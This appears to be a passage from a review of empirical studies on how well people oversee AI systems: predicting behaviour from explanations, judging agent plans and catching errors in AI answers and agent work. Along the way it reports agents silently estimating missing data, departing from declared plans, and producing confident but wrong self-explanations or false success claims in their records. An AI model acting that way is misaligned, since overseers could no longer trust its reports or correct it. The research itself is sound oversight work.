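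People may also misread reasoning that an AI judge finds helpful. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 graduates the reasoning that two models had written while solving simple maths problems. For each of 50 questions, participants saw how a sentence would change if one of four earlier sentences were deleted, and chose which deletion would cause the change. They were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

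One problem asked how far a man runs if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model later wrote that each sprint is 60 metres. The sentence that influenced this step was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although most readers would pick the sentence that restates the problem. Deleting a sentence is a narrow test of influence, because a model can recover a deleted fact from the original problem. A change in one step also may not change the final answer. The result shows that people can't reliably trace how one sentence led to another, which is a different skill from predicting the answer to a new question.

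### Explaining unexpected behaviour

Patient records and short passages limit what can influence an answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), used much less constrained prompts, mostly from real user conversations. They ran language models on these prompts, had an AI investigator flag unexpected behaviour, and then edited the prompts to find its cause.

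The prediction task is to read a conversation with a language model and judge whether a given edit to the conversation would change the model's behaviour. An edit counts as having an effect if it changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change is 15 points or less. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 model explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and in 26 of 30 attempts it misstated the range of numbers the function produces. When the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

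Karvonen and colleagues asked a small and a large model to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five AI predictors of differing ability. The explanations didn't improve predictions. The researchers then trained both models on tens of thousands of explanations from the investigations. Their new explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest less accurate. Strong predictors could already infer a good deal from the conversation, and the trained models gave them confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

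A separate test shows how training can produce this kind of false confidence. Users asked the models to judge whether someone in a story had behaved badly, and added their own opinion. Before training, the small model almost never mentioned the user's opinion when it explained its verdict. After training, it attributed its verdict to the opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, and in 82% of cases where it had not. Someone who read only these explanations would have learned almost nothing about when the opinion mattered. The large model did better, with rates of 61% and 31% respectively.

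Training the models directly to answer "yes" or "no" to whether an edit would change their behaviour worked better. Accuracy improved on new cases and roughly matched that of Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the small one, reading the same conversations. In a further test with two small models, each learned to predict the other as well as it learned to predict itself, which gives no sign of the modest advantage from self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported. To use yes-or-no answers, an overseer must also think of the right edit first, whereas an explanation could alert them to a cause they hadn't considered.

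Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different, which seems likely. A patient record contains a short list of features, so an explanation that names two of them rules out most alternatives, whereas a long conversation contains many more possible causes of the model's answer. In another case, a model asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

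Oversight tasks such as reviewing loan applications with a fixed set of fields resemble the first setting, while overseeing a coding agent is more like the second. Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviour because it was unexpected, the kind of behaviour an overseer most needs help with. Their negative result is probably the better guide for such work, although all their predictors were AI models. Nobody knows whether a human overseer would benefit as the weak predictors did or be misled as the strong ones were.

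### Anticipating behaviour and judging it

Counterfactual prediction and oversight both require anticipating how a model will behave in new cases. Suppose the booking agent explains that it chose the 06:40 flight because it was the cheapest. An overseer can then foresee that it would book a 05:00 flight to save another £2, and can set a limit on departure times before leaving it to work alone. The task can also expose improper influences on a model's decisions. For example, someone who correctly predicts that swapping men and women will change a decision has found a reason to object to it.

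The task doesn't test whether the behaviour is acceptable, so an explanation that accurately describes a bad rule can score perfect precision. Overseers who recognise that the rule is bad can use the explanation to stop the agent, but others may only feel that they understand it. The 28 students became far more confident with explanations but hardly more accurate. If such confidence makes people quicker to approve an agent's work, an explanation could raise the prediction score while lowering the hit rate.

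We don't know whether that happens, because none of these studies measured an oversight outcome. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test practical uses such as finding faults in a model. Karvonen and colleagues call their task a proxy, since anyone able to run the model could try the edit instead of predicting its effect. The result closest to an oversight measure comes from the AI judges in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* When GPT-4's first answer was wrong, the judges were less likely to predict that it would repeat that answer if they had read its explanation. But the study asked them to predict GPT-4's next answer, not to judge whether its first was right.

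The study could have directly tested whether the explanations that improved prediction also helped students catch GPT-4's mistakes. It would have needed only one more question, asking students to accept or reject each answer before and after reading the explanation. The dataset behind the 50 starter questions includes the correct answers, so the study could then have compared the students' hit and false alarm rates at the two points.

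## Laboratory tests of judging a plan before it is carried out

Unlike the prediction tasks, plan validation asks people to judge whether an agent's behaviour will be acceptable. Overseers also make this judgement in practice. Software developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) plan jointly with agents, watch them work and review the results. Developers quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) said that a well-structured plan lets them stop watching an agent, which can then run "for days without interruption". If they approve a faulty plan, there may be nobody watching when it goes wrong.

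### A plan written as logic

Some of the strictest tests of this skill come from robotics, where researchers sometimes specify a robot's behaviour in signal temporal logic. This is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. A simple rule looks like this:

G[0,30](x < 5)

If x is the robot's column on a grid, the rule means "at every step from 0 to 30, stay in a column below 5". G stands for "globally". F, for "finally", requires a condition to hold at least once, so F[0,30](x = 4 ∧ y = 2) means "at some step from 0 to 30, be in column 4 and row 2".

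A specification combines such rules and permits every path that obeys them. It is valid only if all of those paths lead to an acceptable result. In an invented example, the robot wins by reaching a flag in column 4, row 2 within 30 steps. It loses if, before then, it comes within one square of a guard who stands still in column 6.

| Specification | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| G[0,30](x < 5) and F[0,30](x = 4 ∧ y = 2) | Valid, because every permitted path wins |
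| G[0,30](x < 6) and F[0,30](x = 4 ∧ y = 2) | Invalid, because some permitted paths pass next to the guard |
| G[0,30](x < 4) and F[0,30](x = 4 ∧ y = 2) | Invalid, because no path can obey both rules |

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports a search covering 2012 to 2022 that found 25 papers claiming such specifications are interpretable, none of which had tested the claim on anyone but the authors. According to the paper, many researchers call specifications interpretable because the numbers in them have definite meanings, unlike the weights in a neural network, and because many specifications are short enough to write out and translate into English. One published formula includes the condition F[473,491](y < 10.54). A reader can easily translate this as "at some time from 473 to 491, y is below 10.54", but will find it much harder to tell whether a system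 that obeys the whole formula will behave well.

### Judging whether a specification guarantees a win

Siu and colleagues tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the field that studies such logic. In a game of capture the flag on a grid, the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case gave a starting position and a specification for the blue team. Participants judged whether the specification was valid, invalid because no path could satisfy it, or invalid because it allowed blue to lose. They practised with feedback first and earned extra for each correct answer.

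Participants got 45% of the cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Choosing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half the specifications were valid.

People leaned towards approval. They were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large (Cohen's d of 0.82 and −1.12). Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning path and stopped when they found it. That shortcut fails on the second specification in the table above, which permits many winning paths but also some losing ones. Leaning towards approval is the dangerous bias for an overseer because it lowers the hit rate.

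The 45% figure may understate how well people would do as overseers. A participant who rejected a losing specification because they thought no path could satisfy it got no credit, although in practice they would have stopped the robot.

Each specification appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the only obstacle. Participants who were familiar with formal methods did modestly better (a rank correlation of 0.28), but their scores varied widely. People were only very slightly more confident when they were right (d = 0.09), and those who knew formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong, so a manager couldn't use confidence to decide which approvals to double-check.

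### Drawing paths before answering

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people would judge specifications better if they had to work through examples, a teaching method called active learning. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications in a similar game. Two groups had to draw paths on the grid before answering, either three winning paths that obeyed the specification to answer "valid" or one losing path that obeyed it to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the rules. A control group answered without drawing.

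Accuracy was 62% in the control group, 66% among people who drew paths and 67% among those who drew paths and got feedback, with an overall average of 65%. The groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy, but people who drew paths took about twice as long. Confidence again didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Each group had only 13 to 15 people after the researchers excluded participants who had given up. A rough 95% confidence interval for the benefit of drawing with feedback runs from −6 to +16 percentage points, so the method might still be useful.

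An average of 65% looks like a clear improvement on 45%, but the two tests were different.

| Feature | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Expected score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Cases per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Format | Formula, English text or tree | Logic with operators in words, such as "ALWAYS" |
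| Mean accuracy | 45% | 65% |

The results are about 18% and 30% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Leaving out the eight people who gave up probably explains part of the remaining gap. Active learning can't explain much of it, because the control group scored 62% without it.

The tendency to approve also did not clearly reappear in Hurley and colleagues' data, where accuracy didn't depend significantly on whether the specification was valid. The smaller sample may have hidden the effect, or having only two answers to choose from may have changed how people responded.

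People who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed its rules than people who correctly rejected it. Those who approved it had understood what the specification allowed, but hadn't found the losing path. Some of those who rejected it had relied on a path that the specification ruled out, so they were right for the wrong reason. Validating a plan therefore requires searching for the case that goes wrong, as well as being able to say what the system might do. One participant did this by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught, and checking whether the rules would let it.

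### Everyday plans in plain English

Most people who approve an agent's plan will see it written in ordinary sentences. A study by He and colleagues examined plans of this kind with 248 people recruited online, who used an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early language model, for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent's initial plan was faulty in three tasks and sound in the other three.

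The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each action as the agent worked, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The table's figures for trust in the plan come from the group that could do neither.

| Task | Initial plan (1 to 5) | Trusted the plan | Correct outcome: no involvement | Correct outcome: edited plan | Correct outcome: checked actions | Correct outcome: did both |
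|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 87% | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

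People could hardly tell the faulty plans from the sound ones. Across the two groups that couldn't edit, the published averages imply that participants distrusted about 13% of both the faulty and the sound plans. Equal hit and false alarm rates give a d′ of zero. Participants' judgements were right half the time, the same score they would have got by trusting every plan.

Some of the faults were hard to see from the text alone. The currency plan put two exchanges into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it never made the second exchange. The tutorial had covered this rule, but the plan looks fine to someone who has forgotten it. To spot the fault, a participant had to predict how the agent would turn steps into actions. Forward simulation may therefore measure part of the ability needed to validate a plan, at least when the fault lies in how the agent will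 interpret it.

Editing raised the average quality of the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.3, but lowered the quality of the TV repair plan and all three sound plans. Part of this decline was inevitable, since nobody can improve a plan already rated 5. But in the alarm-setting task, people who could edit the plan also got significantly fewer correct results. The researchers excluded four people who produced more than three low-quality plans, so ordinary users might do slightly more damage. Across all six tasks, neither editing plans nor checking actions consistently improved the outcome.

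Editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while checking actions increased effort. People felt less confident about whichever stage they took part in, but their trust in the agent didn't change significantly. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 17 never changed one. One participant explained, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

### Faulty plans and faulty execution

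A plan-validation score covers failures caused by a bad plan, but not those caused by bad execution. The trip to Japan usually failed in execution. Its plan was sound and told the agent to ask the user to choose an itinerary, but when the agent ran without human involvement, it usually chose one itself that didn't match the request. The 81% of people who trusted this plan were scored as correct, but only 6% of the runs succeeded. Checking each action raised success to 23%, while editing the plan did not help.

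The plan for the credit card task lacked a step for finding the full card number, so people who trusted the plan were marked wrong, even though 78% of the runs without human involvement succeeded.

The success rates without human involvement show roughly how much a perfect plan validator could have achieved. Someone who rejected exactly the three faulty plans and let the agent run the other three alone would have stopped about 64% of the runs that were going to fail, but also 38% of those that were going to succeed. A perfect score on the proxy task would therefore have produced mediocre oversight. The numbers would differ for other tasks, and needless rejections do less harm if the user can quickly repair the plan instead of abandoning the task.

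He and colleagues' analysis of all the runs suggests that catching very bad plans matters most. The agent succeeded in 1.8% of runs with a plan rated 1 or 2, 59% with a plan rated 3 or 4, and 67% with a plan rated 5. Of the 717 runs with a plan rated 5, 235 still failed. In 49% of these failures the agent got a detail of an action wrong, and in 48.5% it failed to produce a valid action. Current agents probably make the second mistake much less often.

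Newer agents still stray from their plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three recent open models write plans and then act on them in four sets of tasks, including web browsing and software repair. A rule-based checker counted a plan as followed if the agent completed every step in the declared order, even if it took extra actions in between. The agents followed 12% to 45% of their plans on three of the task sets and 42% to 68% on the fourth. They followed longer plans less often. In one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 followed 73% of its shortest plans but only 6% of those with more than ten steps.

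A person who approves a plan can't assume that the agent will follow it, though stronger models may do so more often. Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake, since the agent may discover a better approach. Some systems enforce the plan with software that controls the order of the agent's work. When Oota and colleagues used such software, the success rate on simulated household tasks rose from 48% to 92%, though some of this gain may come from trying several plans and keeping the best result. Plan validation should be a better proxy for oversight in systems that enforce the plan.

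### Making people examine the plan

How people examine a plan may matter as much as whether they see it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced both a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither.

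Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort, but participants thought the exercise about changing a step was more helpful. That exercise resembles counterfactual prediction, so the result is a reason to doubt that practising such predictions is the best way to prepare people to judge an AI's work. This is only indirect evidence, because the researchers compared prompts and did not test how well people predict.

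Preferences were also a poor guide to results in another study. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) had 24 people use a spreadsheet agent with and without a mode in which they first agreed on a plan. People preferred the planning mode, but the finished spreadsheets were similar.

Short experiments may also make people look more careful than they would be over a working day. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, Zeyu He, Hannah Kim and colleagues (2026) watched 13 people repair flawed plans and run them in sessions of 70 to 171 minutes. Participants trusted the AI-assisted editing tools more as they used them. As they tired, they checked less and began to accept results that merely looked plausible.

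### Data that would connect plan judgements to errors caught

To find out whether plan-validation scores predict good oversight, researchers would need to have people judge a set of plans and then supervise agents carrying out plans. Some of the plans should be faulty, and some should be sound but badly executed. The study would record each person's plan-validation score, their separate hit rates for plan errors and execution errors during supervision, and their false alarm rate. The correlation between plan-validation scores and supervision performance would show whether the test identifies good overseers, though not whether it identifies good interfaces.

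*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people miss small but important errors in records of an agent's actions, so researchers can't assume that someone who approves a bad plan will notice the problem later.

Software companies could collect similar data from real work. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) calls the effect of plan files on outcomes the most pressing open question. It proposes comparing code changes made with and without a plan by how long they take to be accepted and how often developers later undo them. This comparison would show whether plans improve the work. To show whether people who judge plans well prevent more errors, a company would also have to record who approved or rejected each plan and what happened next.

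No published study seems to have linked people's scores at judging plans to what happened when the plans were carried out. The capture-the-flag experiments ended with the judgement, so no robot ever acted on an approved specification. He and colleagues came closest, because 124 of their participants judged plans and could then correct the agent's actions. They didn't report whether the better judges of plans also corrected more mistakes, although this could be checked in the individual records. Comparing their four groups can't establish a link either, because every group judged 50% or 51% of the plans correctly, so these scores couldn't have predicted the differences in outcomes.

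## Laboratory tests of finding errors in AI answers and agents' work

Error detection covers more of an overseer's job than plan validation does, because participants see the agent's actions as well as its plan. Like an overseer, they also have to accept or reject the output, so researchers can measure hit and false alarm rates directly.

Performance on these tests can still fail to predict performance in real oversight. Researchers include many mistakes, tell participants to look for them, and often write the mistakes themselves, so they may differ from the mistakes an AI makes. Delay also has no consequences in most experiments, whereas an overseer who spends half an hour on one answer holds up everyone waiting for it.

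### Planted and natural mistakes

Planted mistakes can be harder to find than natural ones. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compares two sets of bugs in code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI paid contractors to insert the first set, which were subtle errors, preferably ones that an AI reviewer would miss at least once in three attempts. The second set contained natural bugs that a human rater had already pointed out. The planted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average.

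The natural bugs were easier to find because someone had already caught each of them. Mistakes that the raters overlooked never entered the set, and the AI reviewer found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless". A hit rate based only on mistakes people have already reported will therefore tend to be too high.

Researchers can avoid this problem by establishing the right answer to every item before the test. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions that language models had written and the researchers had already checked. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a result breaks a stated condition. One function in the test, for example, returns the items that two lists share, without duplicates. Its faulty assertion kept duplicates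 from the first list, so it would sometimes raise an error when the result was correct.

The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. For detecting errors, that is a hit rate of 0.49 and a false alarm rate of 0.26, or a d′ of about 0.6. They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgement. Written explanations of the assertions didn't help overall, and poor explanations made programmers more confident than no explanation did.

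Agents' work poses a further difficulty because a long record may not show one obvious place where the work went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the step people pick as decisive often comes after the step where a false belief first entered the plan. In a test where people must point to the mistake, the same answer could therefore count as right or wrong depending on who prepared the answer key. In 72% of the failed runs, however, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed.

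### Checking answers on unfamiliar subjects

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested people on questions where the AI usually had more knowledge than they did. This situation is central to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave a first answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. People who talked with the model were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Another group first read arguments the model had written for both answers. They were right 73% of the time, which isn't significantly different from the model's score.

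A longer version of *Confirmation Bias* (2025) gives enough detail to estimate how many mistakes people caught. Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong when asked directly, so there were 192 mistakes in all. People answered 72 of these questions correctly, a hit rate of about 38%. Judging by their overall accuracy, they also rejected roughly 100 of the model's 576 correct answers, a false alarm rate of about 18%. They could tell wrong answers from right ones to some extent, with a d′ of about 0.6. But right answers were three times as common, so people lost more by rejecting right answers than they gained by catching mistakes.

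Even 38% probably overstates their skill, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. The researchers found only 40 cases (21% of the 192 mistakes) in which people had exposed contradictions in the model's replies, worked out the answer from several replies, or both.

In an exploratory analysis, reading both arguments helped people when the model was wrong. As in the meal experiments, the benefit hardly showed in overall accuracy because the model was wrong only a quarter of the time.

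Participants in this first experiment spent only about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources. In the main study, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks, earning $17.50 a question. They saw GPT-4's written answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools. Roughly half of them also saw six questions that GPT-4 had written, which they could investigate to check its answer.

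People with the research questions were right 73% of the time, and people without them 74%. The difference wasn't significant, and neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer would have. People may still have rejected some answers, since rejecting 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones would also give a score of 75%. The participants may have spent as much as 1,700 hours on research in total.

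On average, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The research was still somewhat informative, because their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

Many participants took a lack of contrary evidence as support for the AI's answer. One who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." This reasoning works only if the search would have turned up contrary evidence when the answer was wrong, and a layperson researching surgery or evidence law may not know where to look. Experts reviewed the suggested research questions for the 12 wrong answers and judged only 39% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

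### Answering when you know and deferring when you don't

An earlier experiment had more hopeful results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. The researchers suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

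Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found reason to doubt this. On questions from a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. They did best when they sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

Much of the improvement could come from a simple strategy in which people answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 20 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the rest. Alone, this person would score about 40%. The table shows how they would score with help from different models.

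| Model's accuracy | Model's mistakes that the person can correct | Combined accuracy | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 of 40 | 68% | 20% |
| 90% | 2 of 10 | 92% | 20% |
| 90% | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0% |

In the first row, the pair does better than either the person or the model alone, although the person never evaluates anything the model says. A better model shrinks this gain because it makes fewer mistakes, which is good, but also because its remaining mistakes may lie outside what the person knows. In the last row, the person no longer catches anything, yet combined accuracy is 22 points higher than in the first row, so anyone who judged oversight by combined accuracy would think it had improved.

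The evidence that people used this strategy is indirect. They may have talked longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern whatever their strategy. The strategy also can't explain Bowman and colleagues' results on a second task, in which people had five minutes to answer questions about a long fictional story. Prior knowledge was little use there, but people working with the model still did better than the model alone.

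Recchia and colleagues chose specialised questions for their own experiments partly to make this strategy ineffective. In the preliminary experiment, people's unaided answers were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers recommend comparing any new oversight method with a baseline in which people see only the model's preferred answer and its argument.

### Reviewing a web agent's work

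An agent's record gives people more to check than a single answer, but also more to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people review the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps alongside screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

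In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves, so its mistakes occurred naturally. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer.

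The second study tested three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants identified 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They used each design on different tasks, so these differences may partly reflect task difficulty. Participants who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A summary of the process, like a sound plan, can hide a step that the agent carried out badly.

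The final study compared the existing display with a new interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the full record. Each participant judged four results with each display. Two of the four were wrong, and participants had a flexible limit of five minutes per result. The effect sizes in the table are differences between averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

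| Measure | Existing display | New interface | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Time taken on all results | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when people missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

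People found errors faster with the new interface, but the published averages imply that they didn't find more of them. They made 48 judgements with each interface, 24 of them on wrong results. With the existing interface, they made 35 correct judgements and rejected two good results, so they must have caught 13 of the 24 errors (54%). With the new one, they made 37 correct judgements and rejected no good results, so they must again have caught 13. Accuracy improved slightly only because they rejected two fewer good results.

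All of these estimates are very uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero, and the other intervals include it. Participants could use the web freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks in the new interface made people more confident in wrong results. The researchers used the agent's own record to put a tick beside each requirement it had met, so false claims in the record also got ticks.

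### Looking careful and catching defects

A person can do a lot of checking and still miss the mistake. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, separate three aspects of oversight that researchers often treat as one:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the work, measured by their own ratings.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what they visibly did, such as reading the code, rereading the requirements or running extra tests.
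- **Effective oversight** is whether they found and fixed the defect.

The researchers asked 36 people to complete six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two more, it contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. In the other two, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

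People readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code they handed over at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows how far their checking got.

| What participants did | Number of silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked more than the study required | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
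| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following all of these steps. In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

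A measure that counted any extra checking as oversight would have given people credit in 92% of cases. Many people failed because they didn't know what to check, and in five cases they produced the evidence they needed but didn't understand it. Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. These results fit the theoretical result that people who can already see a model's output need knowledge of the task to judge it.

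Dissanayake and colleagues define effective oversight only by the hit rate and whether people repaired the defect. This measure doesn't penalize needlessly rewriting correct code, so a full test would also need to count false alarms.

### What changes when people expect mistakes

The same experiment suggests how much an instruction to search for mistakes might matter. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". People did extra checks about as often as before, but the checks were more relevant, and people recognised more of the defects that the checks exposed.

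The first round is closer to ordinary work, while the second resembles a typical error detection test, in which people know that some outputs are wrong. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the gap suggests that results from people who expect mistakes may not apply to people who don't.

Alertness may also fade quickly after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it needs replication. If it holds up, tests with closely spaced mistakes will overestimate how well people do when many correct outputs come between mistakes.

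People also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones, a larger share than when cancerous cells were more common. Taking the majority view of seven people made misses slightly more common at this 10% rate, because each person was more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell.

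In a further experiment, Epping and colleagues changed what people expected without changing the real base rate. Workers on a medical image platform labelled a stream of images in which 20% of cells were cancerous, mixed with practice images on which they got feedback. When half of the practice images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the main stream but raised more false alarms. An organisation could try something similar by mixing known mistakes into the AI outputs its reviewers check. This hasn't been shown to work for AI oversight, since the images in the experiment weren't AI outputs.

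A high error rate may also make people less willing to use the AI at all. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The effect was modest for a fivefold rise in the failure rate, but it means an experiment's error rate can change how much people rely on the AI.

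Errors in the AI's work were common in all of the main tests in this section. A quarter of the answers were wrong in Recchia and colleagues' experiments, as were half of the outputs in the assertion study and in the final study of the web agent. The coding agent's first attempt was defective in two-thirds of tasks. Participants therefore probably caught a larger share of the errors than they would with a more reliable system. Studies of fraud detection have the same problem.

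*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that a human working with a team of agents detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors in three real laboratory experiments. These rates are low, but they aren't directly comparable with ordinary hit rates, because other agents also caught errors and may have caught some before the human could.

Careful checking also costs more per mistake found when mistakes are rare. Each freelancer in Recchia and colleagues' study earned $840 for reviewing 48 answers at $17.50 each, and 12 of those answers were wrong. Even if the freelancers had caught every mistake, each catch would have cost $70. If only one answer in 100 had been wrong, each catch would have cost $1,750. A method that works well with 20 minutes per answer may therefore be too expensive for routine oversight.

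### Comparing speed, confidence and hit rate

In all of these experiments, participants' confidence was a poor substitute for measuring the hit rate. Their confidence rose after they researched wrong answers, and when they missed a web agent's errors, they were more confident with the new interface. Programmers who fixed a silent defect were only slightly more confident than those who didn't, averaging 4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second.

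Asking people how thoroughly they checked may be more useful, but only for comparing the same person's work on different tasks. Sixteen participants in the coding study fixed one silent defect but not the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the defect they fixed. Comparing ratings between people was much less informative, because people may use the scale differently.

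Speed is harder to interpret. Participants in the coding study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time probably went into checking, but repairing a defect takes time too. A designer who tried only to make people faster might therefore reduce the checking that catches mistakes.

Saving time is clearly an improvement only if the hit and false alarm rates don't get worse. With the new web-agent interface, people caught the same number of errors and raised slightly fewer false alarms. But across all results, the interface saved only about 12 seconds each, which could easily be due to chance. The larger effect of 0.65 leaves out the errors people missed. That measure could improve while oversight gets worse if people find easy errors faster but stop looking for hard ones.

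### Which mistakes make a test informative

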